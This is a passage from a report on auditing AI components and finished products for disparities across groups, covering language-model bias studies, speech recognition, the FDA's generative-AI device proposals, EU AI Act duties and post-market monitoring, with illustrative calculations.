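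With eight models, that correlation is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.59 to 0.79. Nearly all the decision gaps were close to zero, which left little variation for the stereotype score to predict. The stronger finding is that a model can contain a stereotype that doesn't affect its decisions when the profile contains clear evidence. Real applications often contain less information and are less orderly than these profiles, and Abdullah X cites earlier studies in which changing only an applicant's name did alter hiring or salary recommendations.

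Legal-aid intake is the closest of these tasks to medical triage, since both determine who gets help. The symptom app's maker could use the same design, but should include messages that omit important details, because missing details leave more for a model to guess.

*Invisible Filters* (2025) examined language models that grade transcripts of job interviews. According to *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025), which appears to describe the same work, scores for residents of India and the United Kingdom differed significantly even after the researchers swapped details such as gender, caste and region. They attributed the gap to differences in language. However, Whisper produced the transcripts, and although most of the errors they found were in names, subtler ones may have affected the Indian transcripts more. There were also no human scores for comparison, so some of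 the gap may reflect real differences in the answers. The researchers could have used typed transcripts to test whether transcription errors contributed to the gap, and independent human raters to test whether the answers themselves did.

In 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint on behalf of a deaf Indigenous applicant against the software company Intuit and HireVue, which supplies automated interviews. The ACLU (2025) cites research in which several speech recognizers performed ten times worse for deaf and hard-of-hearing people and got about half their words wrong. HireVue denies the allegations, according to New England Biz Law Update (2025). An error rate that high is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that transcription errors lowered anyone's score. To show that, an auditor would have to rescore the same interviews from accurate transcripts.

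Some newer products skip the transcript and give the recording directly to a model that understands speech. Jung and Choi found that such a model did better than a separate recognizer and language model on noisy Korean questions. But a disparity can remain, and its source is harder to find because testers have no transcript to replace. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared the advice that speech models gave to people with different accents. In pairwise comparisons, answers to Eastern European speakers won only 31.6% of the time and lost to those for every other accent. The answers differed in helpfulness, not politeness. Since these tests measure only the final answer, asking the models to repeat what they had heard would help show whether they misheard the speakers or understood them and still gave worse advice.

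### Moderation filters and AI judges

The two early studies also tested moderation filters. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues cite research showing that hate speech detectors wrongly flag African American English. Steed and colleagues trained RoBERTa to find toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages and measured how often it flagged harmless comments containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The original model's negative associations with these words correlated with the false alarms at 0.59, a higher correlation than for occupations.

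Again, the fine-tuning data mattered more. A large rise in negative associations (one standard deviation) went with 3.7% more false alarms, while a rise of only 10% in the toxic share of training comments that mentioned a group went with 6.3% more. Skipping pre-training was not a solution. It modestly reduced the typical disparity but not the largest ones, such as the one for "gay", and it cut the filter's accuracy from 94.3% to 67.4%.

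*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) offers more hope for repairing the original model. It reports that when a language model is first trained to reduce disparities on one or more tasks, then fine-tuned for another without further correction, the benefit can carry over. The tasks included toxicity and hate speech detection. Steed and colleagues consider this compatible with their own results, because the first step is a form of fine-tuning. Retraining the model on a related task may change what later products learn in a way that adjusting its embeddings does not.

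None of these experiments followed a comment through a whole platform. A false alarm may delay a post by an hour if moderators review every flag, but it removes somebody from the conversation if the filter deletes posts automatically. A system-level test would count how many of each group's harmless posts the platform removed and how many it restored on appeal.

AI judges raise a different problem because companies use them to measure disparities in other components. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, the result depended on how the researchers used the judge. When it picked the best and worst answers from small groups instead of comparing pairs, no accent differed significantly from mainstream US English. A company that tried only one of these methods could have reported a clear disparity or none, depending on which it chose. A judge can also agree closely with people overall and still score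 one dialect slightly too low every time. The judge that graded the summaries for Sanni and colleagues had a correlation of 0.82 with medical experts' ratings, which doesn't rule out that kind of bias.

### When many products share a model

Even a small error in a shared model can have serious consequences if every product built on it fails the same people. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, a qualified applicant has a chance of 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000, of being rejected by all five. If all five follow the same model's decisions, the chance is 20%. An audit of any one employer would find a 20% error rate in both cases.

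Products usually share only some of their components. If the shared model wrongly rejects a share s of qualified applicants, and each employer's own rules independently reject a share r of the rest, then

Share rejected by all k employers = s + (1 − s) × rᵏ

With r at 11% for everyone, here are the results for two groups that the shared model treats differently.

| | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
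| Rejected by the shared model (s) | 5% | 10% | 2.0 |
| Rejected by one employer | 15% | 20% | 1.3 |
| Rejected by all five | 5% | 10% | 2.0 |

An employer's own mistakes partly hide the model's disparity in an audit of that employer alone. The full disparity appears among people rejected for all five jobs. Almost nobody fails five independent checks, so the model accounts for nearly all of those rejections.

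*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) uses the term "component-sharing hypothesis" for the idea that shared parts lead to shared outcomes. In experiments on standard fairness datasets, systems that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often. The effect was generally stronger for individuals than for groups, so an audit that compares only group averages could miss much of it. Results for shared foundation models were mixed, and how much the outcomes converged depended significantly on how each product adapted the model.

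Connor Toups and colleagues (2023) studied commercial systems using 11 datasets of text, images and speech. They found cases that every available system got wrong, and improvements to one system rarely helped with those cases. A customer poorly served by one product may therefore gain little by switching to a competitor.

The theory is less settled than this evidence might suggest. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that a shared algorithm carries risks even when it is more accurate than the methods it replaces and nothing unexpected happens. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether sharing an algorithm makes the same people more likely to be excluded everywhere. One reason for doubt is that decision-makers who don't share an algorithm seldom make independent mistakes. Five recruiters with the same prejudice can shut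 out the same applicants without sharing any software, and five models trained on much the same internet text may do so too.

To measure the effect of sharing a foundation model, auditors could run the same applicants through several products built on it and compare the fraction that all of them reject with the fraction expected if their mistakes were independent. They would also need the same figure for the human decisions that the products replaced.

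### How much weight to give a model's score

Supporters of model-level testing can point out that stereotype scores correlated with disparities in RoBERTa's products, that patterns persisted through prompting, and that losses in speech recognition carried over to later answers. One inexpensive test can also inform every company that uses the model. Skeptics can answer that the link changed direction in some of the earliest experiments, that 28 correlation studies of CLIP found no consistent relationship, and that removing a stereotype from RoBERTa left the product's disparity in place.

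These positions are easier to reconcile if the score is used only to decide what to test first. Suppose an auditor can test only a quarter of the possible cases, such as occupations, and chooses those with the worst model scores. If scores and disparities follow bell curves, the table shows what share of the worst quarter of product disparities the auditor would find.

| Correlation | Example | Worst cases found |
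|---|---|---|
| 0 | Choosing at random | 25% |
| 0.20 | Surname stereotypes and decisions (Abdullah X) | 33% |
| 0.43 | Occupations after fine-tuning (Steed and colleagues) | 44% |
| 0.59 | Toxicity filter (Steed and colleagues) | 53% |
| 0.94 | Occupations after prompting (Sivakumar and colleagues) | 82% |

With a correlation of 0.43, using the scores to choose which products to test is better than choosing at random, but it misses more than half of the worst cases. It therefore makes sense to test products with bad scores early, since a false alarm leads to only one unnecessary test. Skipping the test because of a good score is harder to justify, because a mistake would harm the people the product fails.

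Scores on the product's own task should count for more than scores for stereotypes. If the symptom app's maker is choosing between two speech recognizers, it can reasonably decide which to try first by comparing their error rates on accented medical speech. It should then run the paired dialect stories through the whole app with each recognizer, because the summarizer may correct one recognizer's typical mistakes but not the other's.

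## Testing a finished product when the model inside is closed

Many auditors can't run a component by itself or replace its output. A company that calls a foundation model through an interface can see its inputs and the model's outputs, but not the training data or the supplier's test results. A hospital that buys the company's product may not know which model is inside. Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, notes that this lack of access can make it hard for device manufacturers to ensure quality and safety. They can still test the finished product, and the FDA is considering making such tests the basis of its reviews of medical devices that use generative AI.

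### The FDA's discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the agency published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which asks 26 questions about devices that generate text, images or other content. It is a request for comments, not draft or final guidance. It changes no policy and does not address whether the FDA has the legal authority to carry out its ideas. Comments closed on October 19. According to RAPS's *GenAI*, from a professional society for regulatory specialists, people submitted more than 500, with widely varying advice. The FDA was still only planning a policy in early November, as Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

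Formal rules could take months or years, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA's earlier work on AI devices also began with a discussion paper, in 2019, and key guidance followed years later.

The paper proposes testing the product that a patient or doctor would use, with its instructions, filters and screens in place, and "not the foundation model standing alone or other isolated subcomponent" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). An FDA paper for the agency's outside advisers points out that foundation models may not be medical devices. The agency therefore reviews them mainly through the products that contain them.

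Testing would begin with benchmarking, which means running the product on standard cases outside the clinic. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, lists the ten elements that benchmarks might cover. The last column gives examples of how each group of elements could reveal a disparity in the symptom app.

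| Group | Elements | Possible disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing emergencies; staying within the intended purpose; handling uncertainty | Slower to send speakers of one dialect to emergency care |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge; gathering information; handling numbers; communication | Fewer follow-up questions for patients who write briefly |
| Generalizability | Consistent results; subgroup performance | Less consistent urgency scores for one accent |
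| Agentic conduct | Planning and carrying out tasks with several steps | More failed bookings for patients with unfamiliar names |

Subgroup performance, one of the elements to be tested, covers demographic groups, dialects, accents and levels of literacy. Manufacturers would choose which elements to test based on a device's purpose and risk. If they test subgroup performance separately, they might measure it only on easy questions. An app could answer easy medical questions equally well in two dialects and still miss a heart attack described in one of them. It would be better to report the results for every other element by group.

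The paper also leaves out the numbers that make the oximeter draft useful. Lenz criticizes the paper in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) for not explaining how manufacturers should set the design requirements behind their pass marks, and notes that the FDA is still asking how large the samples should be. Without a margin and an adequate sample, a manufacturer could again test a few people from each group and report no significant difference.

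Clinical confirmation would follow benchmarking, using one of five methods that range from replaying past patients' inputs to running a prospective study. Trained actors are the best of the five for comparing groups, because they can present the same case in several accents. "Shadow deployment", in which the product processes live cases but its output doesn't affect care, uses real patients, but one group may be sicker than another. According to the law firm WSGR, the FDA also raises the possibility of evaluating the clinician and the AI together. For the symptom app, this would show whether nurses catch its mistakes equally often for every group.

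### A confidential file on the model

The FDA also asks about a "Foundation Model Device Master File", in which a model's supplier could voluntarily give the agency confidential information. Device makers could refer to the file in their own applications with the supplier's permission. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists possible contents, including the origin of the training data, known failures, performance by subgroup, commitments about updates and the availability of audit logs. The file would not clear the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to prove that its product was safe and effective. A lawyer interviewed by MedTech Dive compared the file to those that makers of gelatin capsules send the FDA, which let the agency check the ingredients without revealing them to the drug companies that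 buy the capsules.

That confidentiality is a weakness here. Suppose a file shows that a model misreads 9% of messages in one dialect and 4% in another. An FDA reviewer could ask each device maker for results by dialect, but the makers might not have known about the problem while designing their products, when it would have been cheapest to fix. A supplier willing to give the FDA these results should also give them to its customers.

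Suppliers may not file. Innolitics, a consultancy, quotes the paper's concern that they have "limited incentive to disclose", and those with the worst results have the least incentive. Innolitics suggests that openness could become a selling point, which is plausible if hospitals start asking for subgroup results before they buy.

### Whether the FDA has cleared a generative AI device

Reports conflict on whether the FDA has authorized any devices enabled by generative AI. In September 2026, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none enabled by generative AI. The Congressional Research Service also says in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* that there do not appear to be any. But Innolitics says that on December 23, 2025, the FDA cleared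 a product from the company UpDoc with a narrow language-model function under a clinician's supervision.

They are probably counting different things. Innolitics describes UpDoc's product as a fixed protocol with a conversational interface. If the language model only talks to the patient and fixed rules determine the medical decision, the FDA may not count the product as a generative AI device. The official count is therefore zero, but at least one cleared product apparently contains a language model.

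The language model matters to an audit however the FDA classifies the product. If the model misunderstands patients with certain accents, the fixed rules will give those patients the wrong advice. Other generative features don't go through FDA review. The diabetes company Dexcom added one to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 and said it did not need to submit the feature to the FDA, according to MedTech Dive. Some unreleased tools, including one from RecovryAI, have the FDA's "breakthrough" designation, which offers help with development and faster review but does not allow a company to sell the product.

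### The argument over which level to test

People who want to test only the finished product can argue that harm depends on how a company uses a model. The same model might draft appointment reminders in one product and rank patients with chest pain in another. WSGR adds that a product's instructions, document searches, safety filters and screens all affect its performance, so a foundation model's benchmark scores are unlikely to show that the product works. The studies of fine-tuned and prompted models support this. They show that a model's score can't replace a product test, but they don't show that the score has no value. A product test's results can also fail to hold when conditions change. The hospital alert with canceling errors showed no disparity in patients at 90% saturation but showed one at 88%.

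Auditors can test a finished product without access to the component inside it. Michael Sjoding's team used hospital records to find a racial disparity in pulse oximetry, without seeing any manufacturer's algorithm. Such a test can show that a problem exists, but it may not show what to fix, and outsiders can't fix it themselves if the algorithm is secret.

The last argument for product testing is that it makes one company responsible. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want technology companies to be held accountable for these devices because they are best equipped to evaluate what they make. But a product with a closed model has two makers, and the one that sells it may know little about the model. The oximeter's history partly supports product testing, since companies could rely on a supplier's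 clearance instead of checking their own products. However, another study as small as the supplier's would probably have missed the disparity too.

Component testing can reveal problems earlier. The maker of the symptom app could test a speech recognizer on accented medical speech before writing the rest of the app. Such a test is most useful when it closely resembles the product's task.

Testing a component can also take fewer cases than testing the whole product, because later parts of the product may hide a disparity. In the alert example, testing the oximeter rule alone took less than a quarter as many true cases as testing the product. The reduction is less certain for a summarizer, because disagreement among raters adds noise that could offset it.

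The best argument for testing components is that one correction can help many products. If 50 apps use the same speech recognizer, 50 makers might each have to discover the same problem, and those that found it might patch their own apps without telling anyone. A correction by the supplier would reach all 50 apps. Each maker would still need to retest its product, since an app adjusted to compensate for the old errors could get worse.

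The right level of testing, component or product, depends largely on how much the component's job varies between products. An oximeter or a speech recognizer does nearly the same job everywhere, so one large, well-designed test is useful to every buyer. A general language model may summarize symptoms in one product and plan diets in another, and no single test covers both. The FDA's proposal treats all of these as "isolated subcomponents". It would make more sense to always require a product test and add a component test for parts whose job is the same in every product.

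The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has a different objection. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks the agency to judge performance on specific clinical tasks instead of general "competency". The Chamber represents both device makers and model suppliers, so it has an interest in narrower requirements. Even so, testing by task would help reveal disparities, because a broad average can hide a failure on one task, just as a pooled score can hide a failure in one group.

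### Probing a product from outside

An auditor with no access to the model can still test the product with matched pairs of messages, like the dialect stories described earlier. Generative products may answer the same message differently each time, so the auditor should also send some identical messages twice. Suppose the auditor sends each of 400 standard English stories through the app twice, and 40 get a different urgency rating the second time, 20 higher and 20 lower. When the auditor compares the dialect versions with the standard ones, 62 pairs get different ratings, with the dialect version rated lower in 43 and higher in 19.

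The useful figure is the net difference, 43 − 19 = 24 out of 400 pairs, or 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 10. Reporting that dialect changed the rating in 62 pairs would be misleading, because about 40 would probably have changed anyway. The auditor should send both versions of a story at about the same time, so that an update can't affect only one of them, and use a new account for each message in case the product remembers earlier ones.

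If the product accepts both typing and speech, the auditor can bypass the speech recognizer by typing, without access to the app's internals. The following results for urgent stories are invented.

| How the story reaches the app | Ranked too low, standard English wording | Ranked too low, African American English wording |
|---|---|---|
| Typed | 5% | 9% |
| Spoken in a mainstream US accent | 6% | 11% |
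| Spoken in an African American English accent | 12% | 18% |

Typed messages skip the recognizer, so the 4-point difference in the first row must come from a later part, such as the summarizer. With standard wording, changing only the accent adds 6 points, which suggests a problem in the recognizer or the end-of-speech detector. This reasoning assumes that typed and spoken messages go through the same later parts. It also fails if the app sends the recording directly to a model that understands speech, because that model might respond differently to the voice.

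Auditors can make a hidden component's weakness easier to see by choosing cases in which its errors change the final result. Suppose the recognizer makes a critical error, such as losing a "not", in 2% of group A's recordings and 6% of group B's. In ordinary messages, a quarter of these errors make the ranking too low. The auditor then writes messages whose ranking depends entirely on the critical word. Finally, the auditor adds street noise, which raises the recognizer's error rates to 10% for group A and 30% for group B. The last column uses the earlier formula for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with one recording per speaker.

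| Recordings | Ranked too low, group A | Ranked too low, group B | Speakers needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary messages | 0.5% | 1.5% | About 1,550 |
| One decisive word | 2% | 6% | About 375 |
| One decisive word, with street noise | 10% | 30% | About 62 |

With the hardest recordings, the auditor can detect the weakness using 4% of the speakers otherwise needed. But the auditor can infer little from the 20-point difference about how often the app fails real patients, because few of them speak from a noisy street and describe a symptom that one misheard word would change. Estimating that failure rate would require a sample of ordinary messages.

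Comparing versions can also help find the source of a disparity. If the app's maker can choose between two versions of the foundation model, it can run the same pairs through both while keeping everything else fixed. If the gap falls from 6 points to 2, the model contributes to the disparity, at least with these instructions. The model may still contribute if the gap stays at 6, because both versions may have the same weakness. A hospital can't swap the model, but it can compare two products built on the same one. If both products fail on the same stories, the model is a likely cause, though the stories might just be hard.

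Auditors should keep some test cases secret. Innolitics reports that the FDA's paper warns of "contamination", where a public benchmark ends up in a model's training data and inflates its score. According to WSGR, the FDA also asks in the paper whether independent organizations could hold hidden test sets. This could be especially useful for small groups, because one organization could recruit people with strong accents or speech impairments and test many products on their recordings.

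### Terms to put in the contract

A company that builds on a closed model can get some of the missing information by contract. Hall Render recommends that device makers review their suppliers' terms on versions, audit rights and notice of updates. These terms would help the symptom app's maker to find disparities:

| Subject | What to ask for | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Every input and output, with the exact model version and settings | Replaying cases and tracing an error to a component |
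| Fixed versions | A dated version that does not change, and a period when old and new versions both run | Comparing versions before switching |
| Subgroup results | Error rates for a stated task, with the number of people, confidence intervals and failed attempts | Choosing which groups to test first |
| Testing rights | Permission to run large sets of test cases and publish the results | Independent audits |

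The overlap period should be long enough for repairs as well as testing. A retest on saved recordings might take a day, but fixing a problem could take months. The logs will contain medical information, so the contract also has to specify who keeps them, how long they are kept and who may read them.

A small company may have little power to get such terms from a large supplier, but it can save a copy of everything it sends and receives, which requires no permission beyond the ordinary terms of service. Hospitals that buy together could also refuse products whose makers can't provide results by group, which would give those makers a stronger case in negotiations with suppliers.

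### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations, subject to protection for trade secrets. This duty took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2, 2026. Models already on the market when the duty began have until August 2027 to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the models pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

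The Act's list of required contents includes the model's intended tasks, its architecture, the format of its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data. The list doesn't include performance by group. A company could still ask about a known disparity, arguing that it is a limitation. Suppliers that sign a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 promise to answer necessary requests within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances.

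Another part of the Act, closer to the contract terms above, requires the maker of a high-risk product and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs to comply with the law. Many AI medical devices will count as high-risk, but this duty does not apply to them yet. It was originally due to apply from August 2027, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay of up to a year.

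Under the EU's rules, a European company has a right to information about the model it builds on, but the list of required information leaves out subgroup results. Under the FDA's idea, a master file could include those results, but only if the supplier volunteers them, and the device maker might never see them. For now, companies in both places will probably have to ask for subgroup results in their contracts and check them against their own tests.

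## Monitoring for disparities after release

Post-market surveillance means collecting and analyzing evidence on a product's performance after it goes on sale. In the United States, much of it relies on reports of problems. Manufacturers and hospitals must tell the FDA about certain deaths, injuries and malfunctions, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily. This works reasonably well for a cracked sensor or an alarm that fails to sound, but not for a component that gives some patients a falsely reassuring number. If the screen shows 94% when the patient's true oxygen saturation is 87%, the reading looks ordinary, so the nurse has no reason to report it.

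### What the oximeter reports contained

For its 2022 panel meeting, the FDA searched its database and found 11,713 oximeter reports received since January 2000. Staff read the 635 that contained the word "skin" or involved a death, and judged that 99 might concern inaccurate readings. Three of the 99 identified the patient as African American, and another three mentioned skin color, one of which described light skin. The FDA repeated the search in October 2023, almost three years after Michael Sjoding's team had publicized the problem. There were 535 more reports, but the number identifying the patient as African American and the number mentioning skin color were both still three.

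Staff did not read the other 11,000 or so reports, so the true number of reports about inaccurate readings is probably higher. Even so, Sjoding's team found 187 falsely reassuring readings in the University of Michigan's records alone.

The faults reported to the FDA were often ones that people could see or hear. Forty percent of the death reports mentioned an alarm that had not sounded or was set too low. Reports peaked in 2015, when Covidien recalled oximeters because parts of the display might be missing. Fifteen of the 99 reports described an oximeter that kept showing readings after the patient had died, one of the few situations in which anyone at the bedside can tell without a blood test that the reading is wrong.

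Users also had little reason to suspect skin color. FDA sampled 22 oximeter submissions from after its 2013 guidance, and only six of the labels warned that dark skin could affect accuracy. FDA's *Summary Minutes* (2024) describe a patient with emphysema who learned of the problem from his daughter and was concerned that few medical professionals knew about it. At the same meeting, a mother with a nursing background said she had noticed inconsistent readings in her darker-skinned daughter compared with her paler child, a comparison that a nurse looking at one patient cannot make.

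### Reports and recalls for AI devices

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter, accounted for 594 of them. The AI device reports lacked basic information more often than reports about devices in general.

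| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The 73% figure should be closer to 65%, based on the paper's own counts. The researchers did not measure how often reports gave the patient's race or the software version, the details an auditor would need most.

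Even complete reports would miss many disparities, because each describes a single event. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, when only 30 have it. One healthy patient doesn't prove a malfunction, since one in five people given that figure should be healthy, but the 100 results together prove it.

A false negative can end up in the database if a later test exposes it. In one report, a heart analysis was negative, but the patient later had serious chest pain and a CT scan showed that the result was wrong. The manufacturer traced the error to a human analyst, not the software.

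Recalls show that manufacturers do find and correct wrong outputs. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of them. These categories describe the fault, not the patients affected, so they don't show how many of the 109 involved disparities. The study also left out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, so it could miss disparities fixed that way.

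*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared recalls with warnings in the FDA's reports and in the safety notices that manufacturers publish in 18 European countries. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 devices, and 22 of those 43 had no matching warning in either source. The researchers searched by company and product name, so they may have missed some matches. Still, the result suggests that manufacturers often learn of serious problems in ways that leave no public record before a recall.

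Shared components are especially hard to trace in these records. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reports that most regulators' databases do not even mark which devices use AI. An auditor who found a disparity in one speech recognizer could not use those databases to list the other products that contain the recognizer.

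### Comparing outputs with a reference standard

Finding this kind of fault requires comparing the product's output with a reference standard in every group, including for patients whose results look fine. Hospitals already have some of the data. A monthly program could match each arterial blood sample with the SpO2 reading taken just before it and compare the errors by group.

As in the earlier hospital studies, ordinary records have delays between the two measurements and don't include skin color. The FDA's 2022 paper adds that brands, models and reprocessed sensors can vary within one hospital. A monitoring program should therefore log the exact time of each measurement, the device and the sensor, and staff should measure skin tone.

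EquiOx, a study at the University of California, San Francisco, was designed to avoid these problems by measuring skin tone and taking paired readings at the same moment. By February 2024 it had enrolled about 480 critically ill patients, but few had the darkest skin tones.

Average errors can mislead even when the pairs are good, because they depend on how low the patients' oxygen is. Suppose this line describes an oximeter's readings in both groups:

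SpO2 = 19 + 0.8 × SaO2

The oximeter is correct at 95% and reads 1 point too high at 90%. If group A's patients average 95% and group B's average 90%, the hospital will find a bias of 0 in group A and +1 in group B, although the oximeter works the same way for both. The FDA's paper describes a better method, which is to fit a separate line, SpO2 = a + b × SaO2, to each group and compare the lines at a fixed saturation x:

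Difference in bias at x = (aB − aA) + (bB − bA)x

Here the two lines are identical, so the difference is zero at every saturation.

### Choosing whom to check

The hospital alert with two rules misses 4.8% of true cases of low oxygen in group A and 15% in group B. If doctors order a blood test only when the alert fires, every case they confirm is one the alert caught. The measured miss rate will be zero in both groups, however many cases the alert misses. Statisticians call this problem verification bias.

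Testing a few of the patients who don't set off the alert does not solve the problem. For example, doctors might test 40% of patients who set off the alert and 2% of those who don't.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases a month | 425 | 75 |
| Cases the product misses | 20 | 11 |
| Real miss rate | 4.8% | 15% |
| Miss rate among confirmed cases | 0.2% | 0.9% |

The difference of 10 points has shrunk to less than 1. If the hospital knows the two testing rates, it can correct for them by giving each confirmed case a weight:

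Corrected miss rate = (M ÷ 0.02) ÷ (M ÷ 0.02 + C ÷ 0.40)

where M is the number of confirmed cases the product missed and C is the number it caught. But group B would supply only about three confirmed misses a year. Each would stand for 50 patients, so one more or one fewer would move the corrected rate by 4 or 5 points. The correction also assumes that doctors chose at random among patients with no alert, when they more likely tested those who looked unwell. It is much better to choose patients at random before anyone sees the product's output.

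### How long detection takes

Suppose the hospital checks a random one in five of its patients. The number of confirmed cases from group B each month is

10,000 × 15% × 5% × 20% = 15

By the earlier calculation, detecting this product's disparity takes about 133 true cases per group, and the hospital would need about nine months to collect them. In that time, the product would miss about 68 more group B patients than it would at group A's miss rate. The figure of 133 assumes equal numbers of cases from each group. Group A supplies 85 confirmed cases a month, and using all of them would shorten the wait to between four and seven months, depending on the statistical test.

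The hospital could save more time by changing what it checks. The table shows the effect of dividing its 2,000 monthly checks equally between the groups, or of testing the oximeter rule alone, which requires only about 29 true cases per group.

| Monitoring plan | Confirmed group B cases a month | Months to detect the disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Whole product, random patients | 15 | 8.9 |
| Whole product, checks divided equally | 50 | 2.7 |
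| Oximeter rule, random patients | 15 | 1.9 |
| Oximeter rule, checks divided equally | 50 | 0.6 |

Dividing the checks equally between the groups wouldn't increase the total, but it would mean taking blood from two-thirds of group B's patients and only 12% of group A's. That would be hard to justify for a painful test, and few hospitals could take 2,000 extra arterial samples a month. They could instead use patients who already have arterial lines, as EXAKT did, although the results might not apply to healthier patients. The symptom app's maker has an easier task because its reference check only requires a typist to listen to a recording. With patients' consent, it can check as many recordings from a small group as it can afford.

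### Control charts and repeated benchmarks

Factories have long used control charts to notice when a process changes. Staff plot a figure such as the miss rate each month and investigate if it crosses a limit. The usual upper limit is

p + 3√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the normal miss rate and n is the number of confirmed cases that month. Suppose the normal rate is 5% in both groups and a fault raises it to 15% in group B. With 15 confirmed cases a month, group B's chart crosses its limit when the product misses at least four, which would take about six months on average. A single chart for all patients, with 100 confirmed cases a month, crosses its limit at 12 misses, and that would take about three years. A cumulative chart, which adds up each month's excess over the expected number of misses, usually reacts sooner to a small but lasting change.

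These charts detect only changes if the limit comes from the group's own past results. Oximeters misread dark skin from the start, so such a chart would have shown a steady line for decades. The limit should come from a pass mark chosen in advance. Manufacturers may not supply a starting figure for each group, since *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that many public summaries of device clearances omitted demographic information.

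According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI also suggests that manufacturers could rerun benchmarks periodically or have clinicians review a sample of outputs. Rerunning a benchmark is inexpensive. Because the cases stay the same, any change in the score larger than chance would explain must come from the product. But a repeated benchmark cannot detect a change in the patients, such as when a clinic opens in a neighborhood where many people speak another dialect.

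The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, proposes rerunning existing test data and monitoring performance through registries that combine results from many health systems. The registries would be essential for finding disparities. If the original test included two people with dark skin, the manufacturer could repeat it every year and still learn almost nothing about performance for people with dark skin.

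Clinicians' reviews have a similar limit, because a doctor who reads the symptom app's summary without hearing the patient will find it fluent and plausible. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), Marcus Schabacker, who runs the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, questions how much protection a nominal human review of X-rays gives, since a clinician may only glance at the image. Hospitals should measure how often reviewers catch errors, separately for each group.

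Schabacker also says ECRI has an FDA contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use, though he gives no timetable. He advises hospitals to decide, before introducing a device, who has the authority to intervene. Otherwise, a chart could cross its limit while each department waits for another to act.

### When a supplier changes the model

A product built on a foundation model can change without its maker doing anything, because the supplier may update the model behind the interface. In its paper, the FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate such changes. Updates are common even in more conventional devices. *From model failure to system harm*, a review of AI safety in healthcare, cites a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved AI devices for radiology had received new software versions.

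The symptom app's maker could send the same 400 stories through the app every day and compare the urgency ratings with those from the first day. In the earlier example, about 40 ratings changed between two identical runs because the model's answers vary. The standard deviation of that number is about 6, so more than 58 changed ratings would suggest that the supplier had altered something.

The maker would then have to check whether the change hurt any group, which an overall error rate could hide. Suppose an update cuts errors on standard English from 5% to 3% and leaves errors on a dialect at 9%. If 15% of patients speak the dialect, the overall error rate falls from 5.6% to 3.9%. Neither group is worse off, but dialect speakers' error rate has gone from 1.8 times everyone else's to 3 times. If the update instead raised the dialect's error rate to 12%, the overall rate would still fall,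 to 4.4%. The maker should therefore compare both versions separately for each group before switching.

Frequent updates also limit what monitoring can find. If the supplier changes the model every three months, a monitoring program that confirms 15 group B cases a month will have only 45 for each version. If the product misses seven of them, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from about 8% to 29%. Combining results from several versions gives more data but may average a bad version with a good one. A product that changes this often has to be checked for disparities mainly through tests before each update.

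The FDA is considering several levels of control over changes, from notes in a manufacturer's own quality records to agency approval in advance. A middle option is a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer and the FDA agree beforehand which changes will not need a new application. Such a plan could require that no group's error rate rise by more than a stated margin. It would work only if the manufacturer could keep the old model running while testing the new one.

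### Whether monitoring can justify less evidence before release

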